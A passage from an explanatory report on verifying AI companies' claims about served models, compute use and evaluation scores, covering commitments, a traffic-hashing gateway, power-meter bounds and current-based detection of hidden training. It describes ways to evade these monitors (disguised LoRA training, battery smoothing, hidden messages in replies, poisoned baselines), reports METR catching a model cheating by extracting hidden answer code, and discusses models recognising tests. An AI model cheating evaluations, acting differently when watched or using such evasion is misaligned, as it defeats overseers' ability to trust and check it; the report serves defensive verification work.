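4. The verifier picks random positions, and the provider reveals the records there. The tree lets the verifier check that each one belongs to the committed list without seeing the others.
5. The verifier scores the revealed features against a library of 96 reference patterns from the claimed model. It rejects the session if the differences exceed what honest hardware would produce.

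Making the commitment increased running time by 18.5% when the provider handled one request at a time, but by no more than 2.1% when it handled 32 together. All 17 substitutes that Liu tried failed the check, including models trained to imitate the right features. None of the 112 honest samples on the main test model failed, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.6%. The three models had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Liu makes no claim about fully retrained substitutes.

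A commitment fixes the records, but it does not prove that they came from the process that wrote the reply. A provider can still answer with a substitute and run the claimed model separately to produce the records. Liu argues that a provider would save little by doing this, because on his system it took 97% as long as honest service. He acknowledges that the figure comes from one setup and ignores some possible savings. The argument also applies only to providers trying to cut costs, and a company that wanted to hide a particular model's behaviour might be willing to pay to run both.

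Other systems have the verifier recompute part of the work. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records and hashes the values at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and the client reruns selected blocks inside a trusted execution environment. Liu reports an overhead of 14% to 83%. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that starts at a random value in the output and follows a random path back to the input, testing each value along it against the true weights. To cheat undetected, a provider would need a false record that was consistent along many different paths. These checks take much less work than a full proof, but the verifier needs access to the true weights, directly or inside protected hardware.

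### Pairing an output test with a rerun

Suppose a provider sells access to a model M and has published a commitment to the weights it says it serves. A verifier can check the claim in two ways. The output test compares replies bought from the service with replies from a reference copy of M. The rerun regenerates a random sample of customers' replies, using the original seeds and the committed weights.

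| What the provider does | Output test | Rerun with committed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to M but serves everyone a cheaper model | Usually catches it | Catches it |
| Commits to M and serves it to auditors, but gives customers a cheaper model | Misses it | Catches it |
| Commits to M but sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model | May miss it | Catches it if the sample is large enough |
| Commits to M but serves a quantised copy | May miss it | Catches it with enough text |
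| Commits to a cheaper model under M's name and serves that | Usually catches it if the reference is genuine | Misses it |
| Does the same and also supplies the reference copy | Misses it | Misses it |

If a provider diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model and the verifier reruns 50 replies, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one came from the substitute. But if the rerun flags every substituted reply and also 1% of honest ones, an honest provider has about a 39% chance of at least one flag among its 50 replies. If the verifier acts only when at least three replies are flagged, the false-alarm rate drops to about 1.4%, and the chance of catching the dishonest provider is still about 92%.

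The rerun fails completely in the last two rows because, like a proof of inference, it tests replies only against the weights the provider committed to. The output test covers these cases as long as its reference comes from a source other than the provider. When M is an open model, the verifier can download the weights from M's developer and can also check directly whether those weights match the commitment.

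For a closed model, the developer is often also the provider, and its official service may be the only reference available. Suppose the developer advertises M but runs a quantised version on its official service and commits to the quantised weights. The output test shows that two samples from the quantised model agree, and the rerun shows that the replies match the quantised weights. Both results are accurate, but neither test compares the service with M. The two channels use quite different calculations but fail together because both references came from the prover.

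An outside evaluator could reduce this dependency by keeping its own commitment to the weights it tested, along with a sample of the model's replies. Both checks would reveal a later switch to the quantised version. But if the developer had already given the evaluator the quantised version, the evaluator's records would match it too.

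## Measuring compute from network traffic and electrical power

A verifier who knows which weights produced every reply still doesn't know what else the company's chips were doing. They may have been idle or training a model that the company never declared. The chips' logs are weak evidence because the company controls the software that writes them. But a data centre can't work without exchanging data and drawing electricity, and a verifier can measure both from outside the chips.

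*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, two of which use these kinds of measurement. One uses network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, and the other uses analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. Both could work with chips already installed, but Baker and colleagues expect that both could be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems.

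The measuring equipment has to be on site. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this traffic stays on the internal network, where an outside eavesdropper cannot see it. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, but a load of that size doesn't show that a building is an AI facility. The methods below therefore apply to data centres that the verifier knows about and can enter.

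### A gateway that hashes the traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a "Secure Gateway Device" on every data link between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. It is meant to stop a company from running an undeclared workload and secretly sending out the results. For outgoing data, it works as follows:

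1. The gateway overwrites any part of the traffic that could carry a hidden message, and releases the data on a fixed timetable.
2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
3. The company stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the company has to send the matching originals to a protected facility.
5. Computers there check the originals against the hashes, rerun the declared computation, and report whether it gives the same results.

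Incoming data goes through the same kind of process in the other direction. The verifier receives the hashes and the final result, but not the customers' questions or the model's weights.

Each hash is a commitment to a record's contents, so checking the stored record against it reveals later changes, but only the rerun can show that a record was already false when it left the building.

Networks send data in small blocks called packets, and each packet has a header with some fields that the sender can fill in freely. A company could hide a message in those fields or in the gaps between packets, which is why the gateway overwrites the fields in step 1. It sets some fields to zero. It fills others, such as sequence numbers, with random numbers, because an attacker who can guess them may be able to hijack the connection.

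### Watching the same signal

The company fears that the part of this device that computes the hashes will leak company data to the verifier, and the verifier fears that the company will tamper with the hashes. A processor that both sides trusted would solve both problems but would be very hard to obtain. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance that a capable adversary has not sabotaged a chip during its design or manufacture.

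Their design uses *passive optical splitters* instead. A splitter divides the light in a fibre into two beams that carry the same signal, and contains no processor or software. On the link that carries the hashes, one beam goes to the verifier and the other to the company. The company has the original data, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is on the line. One-way optical components prevent the company from using its branch to interfere with the verifier's.

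A dishonest hash processor could also leak information through the timing of its messages. To prevent this, the company runs a component that forwards the hashes at regular intervals. The verifier has a splitter after that component and can compare the hashes entering the component with those leaving it.

Whoever chose the random numbers for the packet headers could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each picks a string of bits and publishes a commitment to it, and then both reveal their strings. They combine the strings with a rule that gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the company picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can choose its string after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one of them chose at random. Both then use splitters to check that the gateway put the agreed numbers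 into the packets.

### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would cost too much, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose that a share p of the records is false. A record picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − p, and k records picked independently are all genuine with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The verifier's chance of finding a false record therefore has the same form as in Song's sampled proofs:

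P(sample contains a false record) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of records are false and the verifier issues 3,200 challenges. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records. A sample of 3,200 works as well for a trillion records as for a million, which makes the method practical for a very large data centre.

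The chance of detection falls quickly as false records become rarer. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the same sample has a 27% chance of containing one, and the verifier would need about 32,000 challenges to raise that chance back to 96%. A company that needed to send out only one short message could hide it in a single record among billions, and the verifier would almost certainly miss it.

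The formula also assumes that the rerun detects every false record. If it detects only half, p is effectively 0.05%, and the chance of detection with 3,200 challenges drops to about 80%. The verifier has to treat a missing original as a failed check, since otherwise the company could claim to have lost incriminating records.

### What the gateway would miss

The largest remaining leak is through the replies themselves. Unless reruns have to match exactly, a company could hide information in its choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would allow about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that every chip is busy and that the company controls all the text. Faking hardware failures would leak far less, about 1,000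 bits a day.

The gateway also covers only traffic that crosses the boundary. A company could train a secret model inside the data centre, and the hashes would show nothing unusual unless the results left through the gateway. The company could bypass the gateway with a hidden radio transmitter or by sending signals along the power lines, so the scheme also needs physical monitoring of the building. Taps on the internal network could monitor the chips more directly. However, Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem to establish from that traffic that a cluster ran only the workload its operator claimed.

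Nobody has yet shown that the complete device works. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 million bits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre commonly carries 100 billion. They argue that existing network hardware can do each job at full speed and a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### A limit on hidden work from energy use

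Electricity provides evidence about work that never leaves the building, because every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared compute a company could hide from a verifier who has a trusted meter on the power supply. They start by dividing up the energy that a machine uses over some period:

total energy = r × D + r′ × H + O

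D is the number of declared operations, and H is the number of hidden ones. The energy per operation is r for declared work and r′ for hidden work. O is overhead, such as cooling and the power idle chips draw.

The verifier knows the total and has been told D, so it could calculate H if it also knew r, r′ and O. But the energy per operation varies widely, and the company controls most of the causes. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that the number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, with 8-bit operations using much less than 32-bit ones. The values being multiplied changed it by a further factor of up to 1.88, because transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying by zero switches few of them. The researchers could not vary the chip's voltage, but estimated that it might add another factor of about 1.5.

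The verifier has to accept any reading that an honest company could have produced. The highest honest reading comes from declared work at its most expensive, r_max, with the highest overhead, O_max. A cheat would do the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the difference on hidden operations. If each hidden operation costs at least r′_min, then:

H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + (O_max − O_min)] / r′_min

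The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's spare capacity. Let M be the number of operations the machine could do over the whole period in the declared number format, and let h = D/M be the share that the declared work uses. If hidden work can use a format that runs γ times as fast, the remaining share, 1 − h, has room for at most (1 − h) × γ × M hidden operations.

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of M. It is the smaller of two limits:

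- energy limit = h × (r_max − r_min) / r′_min + (O_max − O_min) / (r′_min × M)
- capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Declaring more work increases the amount of energy whose use the verifier can't determine, which makes undeclared work easier to hide, but it also leaves less capacity on the machine to run that work. β is largest where these two limits are equal. Since the company decides how much work to declare, the verifier has to plan for that worst case.

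### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a machine can do 100 units of work per day and its owner declares 50. A declared unit uses between 1.0 and 1.5 kWh, a hidden unit uses at least 1.0 kWh, and overhead is between 20 and 30 kWh. Hidden work runs no faster than declared work, so γ is 1.

An owner who honestly declares 50 units could use as much as 50 × 1.5 + 30 = 105 kWh in a day. A dishonest owner could do the declared work with 50 × 1.0 + 20 = 70 kWh and use the other 35 kWh for 35 hidden units, and the meter would still read 105 kWh. There is room for 50 more units, so energy is the tighter limit and β is 0.35. β is highest, at 0.40, when the owner declares 60 units, because both limits then allow 40 hidden units.

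Now suppose the verifier reruns the declared work and finds that each unit uses between 1.0 and 1.1 kWh. An honest day with 50 declared units could then use at most 85 kWh, which leaves a cheat only 15 kWh for hidden work. Knowing more about the declared work cuts β from 0.35 to 0.15, even though the meter is no more accurate.

### Measurements on a real chip

For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the verifier could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Under that assumption, each declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The most energy-efficient hidden operations used about 0.51 picojoules each, and overhead varied by 41.2 watts.

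These values give a worst-case β of 1.16, which means the meter could not rule out hidden work totaling 1.16 times the operations the whole machine could do in the declared format. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the machine, and hidden work running at double speed on the remaining 58% gives 1.16.

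The figure is an upper bound and may overstate the danger, because it combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and one machine may not be able to achieve all three at once. To test what was possible in practice, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs. In the honest run, the chip did the declared work on values that used a lot of energy, then sat idle. In the cheating run, it did the same number of declared operations on values that used less energy, and spent the energy saved on hidden 8-bit work. The cheating run passed the energy test while hiding work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

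The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, which makes this a weak check. However, the 0.51-picojoule operations multiplied zeros, which uses the least energy but computes nothing useful.

### Pairing the meter with a rerun

Baker and colleagues had proposed pairing power measurements with partial reruns. The reruns check whether the declared computations are genuine, and the power sensors check whether those computations account for all the work the site did. Kimpson and colleagues estimated how much such additions would help. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

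| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from a rerun at the same chip settings | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The rerun makes a large difference in this table only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the company ran its chips, because the voltage changes with the clock speed. Otherwise, β stays at about 1, and the rerun adds almost nothing beyond what the verifier gains from knowing the number format. Kimpson and colleagues say no method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use. An antenna next to the rack might reveal the clock speed by picking up the chip's radio emissions.

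The β value of 0.34 also depends on the assumption that the verifier's chips' energy per operation is within 0.05 picojoules of the company's. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, but nobody has measured the gap between different kinds of hardware. If that gap were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

The step to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute. The researchers measured part of a real language model running on real text and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy would allow only a fifth as many operations. But they tested only two versions of one part of a model, and a cheat may find useful work that takes less energy per operation.

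If the bound of 0.059 applied to a site with 10,000 chips, the company could hide the equivalent of 590 chips working at full speed all the time. Nobody has shown that it does, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and have no version of the bound for a whole facility. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory but would not be in a real inspection.

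All these figures are valid only if the declared work really ran. In the invented example, suppose the owner declared 50 units but did none of them. After 20 kWh of overhead, 85 kWh would be left for hidden work, so the machine could do 85 hidden units instead of 35 and the meter would still read 105 kWh. Only another channel can show that the declared work took place.

A rerun is only partial evidence that this machine did the declared work, because the company could have computed the outputs elsewhere, or kept them from an earlier run, and used this machine for something else. The Secure Gateway Device could help by recording when each output left the building and hashing everything that came in. Even so, a disguised file of ready-made answers might get through, and Cankaya and colleagues establish no limit on what a company could hide in incoming traffic.

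The company might also declare a program that reproduces perfectly in a rerun but does far less real computation than declared, much as in the Hollow-LLM attack. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes testing for such programs and predicting how much power an efficiently run workload should draw.

### Recognising training from its power pattern

The calculation of β uses only total energy and ignores how power varies over time. That pattern can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeats a cycle many thousands of times. Each cycle processes some data, computes how each weight should change, and then updates the weights, a step that inference doesn't have.

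For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia's chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once per second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but its accuracy dropped to between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of disguised training that it had not seen before. The classifier also depends on genuine readings. A company that controlled the monitoring software could fool even a better classifier by replaying old readings from permitted work.

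In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times per second. They recorded five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because power briefly dips while the chip moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic.

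They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. The fourth used a technique called *LoRA* to train only a small set of extra weights, in short bursts between long periods of inference. The classifier caught this only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule that checks for the dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a company would lose a good deal of computing time even if its disguise worked.

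A sensor on every chip would be a lot of equipment to install and guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results, about once per second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, and the researchers tracked it with a method from sonar.

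In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would smooth away the rhythm. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, models trained with this disguise needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same quality.

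Those results come from a mathematical model of a data centre's power use, and nobody has tested the method on a real one. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would also trigger a detection. A company with enough batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal completely.

### Comparing the current with a baseline

All three classifiers depend on the researchers' idea of what training looks like or how someone might disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that doesn't require guessing how a cheat would disguise training. The verifier records a chip's supply current while the chip does only permitted work, and later flags any current that looks different.

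Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. A program used recordings of these activities to learn the normal range of 25 features of the signal, such as how its strength was spread across frequencies. A second set of recordings determined how unusual a five-second window had to be before the program flagged it.

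The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Most of these windows came from recordings Kimpson had used while developing the method. For a fairer test, he ran the check as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings he had kept separate. On that day, training alternated with permitted inference in episodes of five seconds to four minutes. The monitor raised an alarm when the check flagged three out of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

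The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms in that half hour, which is too short to rule out a true rate as high as six per hour during inference. The separate day also included no prompt reading.

The model had only 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip, while large training runs use thousands. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise to evade it, or against the LoRA disguise that had caused problems for the earlier classifiers. A company that serves many models would also need many more baseline recordings, and the study doesn't show how well the method would work in that case.

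The baseline is also an obvious target for tampering, because the verifier has to record it on the company's own chip. Kimpson tested what happens when the baseline is incomplete or corrupt.

| State of the baseline | Hidden training | Alarms during permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours |
| No recordings of idling or prompt reading | Caught, but most episodes began during an alarm | Almost constant when the chip was idle |
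| Idling used to set the alarm level but not to learn what is normal | All 188 episodes missed | None |
| 18 windows of training added to the 340 used to set the alarm level | Hardest disguise missed completely | Fewer than before |

The verifier would quickly notice the constant alarms in the second row. In the last two rows, the monitor stays quiet and seems to work well. The 18 windows in the last row are only 90 seconds of training, which a company might run unnoticed during the recording.

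Kimpson recommends testing the monitor by deliberately running some training to see whether it raises an alarm. This would expose the fault in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary, undisguised training, but not the fault in the last row, where it still caught more than 99%. To expose that fault, the verifier would have to test the monitor with training that resembled permitted work as closely as a cheat's would. Inspectors also need to supervise the recording of the baseline and spread it over several days, because a monitor using a short baseline from one day flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

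### The kind of work and the amount of work

A supply-current check can identify almost every window of training, while an energy bound based on a power meter may miss hidden work equal to 41% of a machine's capacity. These results are consistent because the first method recognises a kind of work and the second is meant to count operations.

The energy bound checks only total energy, so a cheating company could run any operations in any order within the permitted range. But hidden training has to read data, calculate changes and update weights, and these steps leave a pattern in the current. A company could therefore satisfy the energy bound and still set off Kimpson's alarm. The hidden work in the 0.41 experiment might have set it off too, but nobody has run the two tests on the same machine.

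Recognising a kind of work also doesn't show how much of it took place. Suppose a company declares a 100-day training run and secretly continues it for another 20 days on chips that it says are training a different, permitted model. The baseline would include training, so the current would look normal throughout. To check the claim that training took C operations, the verifier would need the energy measurement and a rerun. The supply-current check is much more useful at a site where the company has promised to do only inference, because any training there would break the rules.

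The two measurements could also strengthen each other. The fall in β from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on assuming that a cheater would run realistic AI workloads rather than artificial ones that use very few resources. If checking the electrical current could rule out those artificial workloads, the verifier would have evidence for that assumption. Encouragingly, Kimpson's monitor flagged non-AI work almost every time, but he tested only a few kinds, none designed to look like inference.

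## Confirming evaluation results

Traffic and power measurements can limit how much work a company hides, but they don't show how capable or safe its model is. Customers and regulators mostly rely on test scores for that. The claim "model M scored S" contains five narrower claims, any of which can be false independently of the others: M gave the answers, the test used the stated questions, the testers used the stated set-up, they marked the answers by the stated rule, and M had not seen the questions in training.

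| Part of the claim | Evidence that can check it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| M gave the answers | A test inside attested hardware, or a proof for each answer | Whether customers get the same model |
| The test used these questions | A hash of the questions, published in advance | Whether the questions are sound |
| The testers used this set-up | A second evaluator's run, or signed logs of the settings | Whether another set-up would give a very different score |
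| They applied this scoring rule | Full transcripts that someone else can mark again | Whether the rule is sensible and the transcripts are genuine |
| M had not seen the questions | Held-out questions that no model has processed | Whether M recognised that it was taking a test |

Signed logs are the weakest of these if the company writes them itself, and worth more if the evaluator's own equipment records the settings.

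### Repeating the test

A second run rarely gives exactly the same score, because models choose their words partly at random. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the score between runs on the same questions, is at most:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of up to 3.2 points, so a gap of five or six points could be chance. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran the same compressed model on three set-ups with 500 questions from MMLU. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attributed the differences to random sampling.

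Much larger gaps usually mean that the two runs differed in some other way. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with another.

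The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Across six reasoning-effort settings, Astra scored 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. The best run cost $18,817 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

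Both scores can be right. The lower one is useful for comparing models from different companies, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it. If a second evaluator repeated the Standard run and got about 63%, that would support the lower score without being evidence against the higher one.

Score comparisons can mislead when people leave out which harness produced each score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which also appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Rechecking the 99.9% or the 7.8% alone would not have exposed the mistake, because both scores were genuine.

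OpenAI had argued for its own set-up a few weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with clear labels. But the Provider Adapter makes the evaluator more dependent on the company, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the model carries from one request to the next.

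### One set of attempts and three scores

Evaluators can also get very different results from the same attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR caught Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

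| How METR counted the cheating it detected | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The interval in the middle row is so wide because removing the cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks. The rows disagree because METR counted different things as success, and the disagreement doesn't suggest that anyone tested the wrong model or falsified a log.

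If a second evaluator applied METR's usual rule and also got about 11 hours, that would show the result was repeatable, but not that the rule was right. Both evaluators might also miss the same cheating. Under the usual rule, every undetected cheat counts as a success and makes the model look more capable. Full transcripts help more than another run, since other people can read them and decide for themselves which attempts were legitimate.

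METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models on software and research tasks. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

### A faulty test that everyone shares

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, each with automated tests that check whether a solution works. Two evaluators who submit the same solution should get the same mark. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems, which it had picked because models often failed them. OpenAI found that at least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

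Agreement between evaluators does not protect against this. In the extreme case where the tests rejected every correct solution to those 82 problems, a model that solved all 500 would score only 83.6%. Every evaluator would confirm that score and underestimate the model by 16.4 points.

The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Flawed tests can favor such models, because a model that reproduces the original programmers' solution may pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct solutions. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models had failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. For the same reason, the audit would mostly have missed tests that accept wrong solutions.

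An evaluator can find such faults only by examining the questions and tests, or by using a benchmark whose questions came from different people. If a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another meant to measure the same skill, at least one of them may be faulty, and it is worth checking both before relying on either score.

### Questions the model has not seen

Models are often exposed to benchmark data before they are evaluated on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that exposure inflates scores more in larger models.

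A company can also inflate a score without any exposure by choosing what to publish. According to research by Singh and colleagues that Trask and colleagues cite, one leading lab privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published the top scorer. If all 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of one point, the top score would be about two points too high on average. Recounting the original votes would confirm the inflated score, but collecting new votes on the published model would usually lower it.

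Held-out questions address the risk that a model has trained on the test, but using them can easily expose them. When an evaluator sends questions to a closed model through the company's ordinary interface, the company receives them as readable text. It may promise not to store them, but Trask and colleagues point out that they could still end up in later training data by accident. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but companies rarely share the weights of their leading models.

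### Evaluation inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment can hold both the company's weights and the evaluator's questions without showing either to the other side. The design by Schnabl and colleagues works as follows:

1. The company and the evaluator each check the environment's attestation.
2. The company sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and marking program.
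3. The environment hashes all of these, runs the test and calculates one overall result.
4. It signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes, and publishes the statement in a public log.

If the hardware is sound and someone has examined the scoring program, the statement covers the model, the questions, the set-up and the scoring rule together. The method can't show that the model had never seen the questions before, but it can keep them secret for the next test.

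Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It ran on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without protection, and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the unprotected processor, while the protected version cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost comes from using ordinary processors, and they expect that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

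The attested score was also for the compressed copy, which got 51.4% on MMLU. The uncompressed model got 58.9%, though with a different context size. The protected environment can certify that it made the compressed copy from a particular original, but the copy's score may still be a poor estimate of the original's.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a pilot with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a protected Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, held by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, encrypted the questions, then decrypted and marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a similar test with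 its own private questions. The quoted computing overhead of less than 5% is Nvidia's figure, not a result from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review caused more delay than the hardware did.

The design lets each side hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. Gemini needed some of Google's own private functions, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its hash. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation, the report of what had happened there.

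The pilot protects much better against accidents than against deception by Google. A question that stays encrypted is unlikely to end up in a training set, which is a risk even with an honest company. But an evaluator who suspected Google of substituting a different model would need evidence from someone else, because attestation is weak evidence when the suspected party owns the servers and has physical access to them.

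Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that a cheat would have to break every system to forge matching results. However, each additional system holds another copy of the secret weights and questions, which makes a leak more likely. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that both are broken is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one leaks the secrets is 9.75%.

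### Proving a score

A mathematical proof can confirm a score without relying on a chip maker. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues generated a zkSNARK, a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof, for each of a model's answers and combined these proofs into evidence for a score. The company can publish all the proofs together, which also reveals the model's answers, or add another proof that reveals only the score.

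For a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters, each token the model wrote needed its own proof, which took 2,781 seconds to produce and 2.69 seconds to check. The table shows how long it would take to test a model on 500 questions with 100-token answers, calculated from speeds that researchers measured.

| Method | Model size | Machine time for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected GPU, Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 4 minutes |
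| Attested ordinary processor, Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion | 7.5 hours |
| Proofs in 2024, South and colleagues | 250,000 | 4.4 years |
| Proofs with FlashProve in 2026 | 400 billion | 8 minutes |

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve changed that in November, though its figure in the table excludes the initial commitment to the weights. The score would apply to the integer version of the model, and evaluations with long conversations or many steps would not fit in FlashProve's window.

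A proof confirms that a test's score was calculated correctly, even if the test is bad. South and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A proved score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, would still include the results of every flawed test in the benchmark.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is taking a test. A model that can do this may behave well during tests and differently elsewhere. Unlike a flaw in one benchmark, this can distort the results of every behavioural test, even if the tests come from different evaluators and share no questions.

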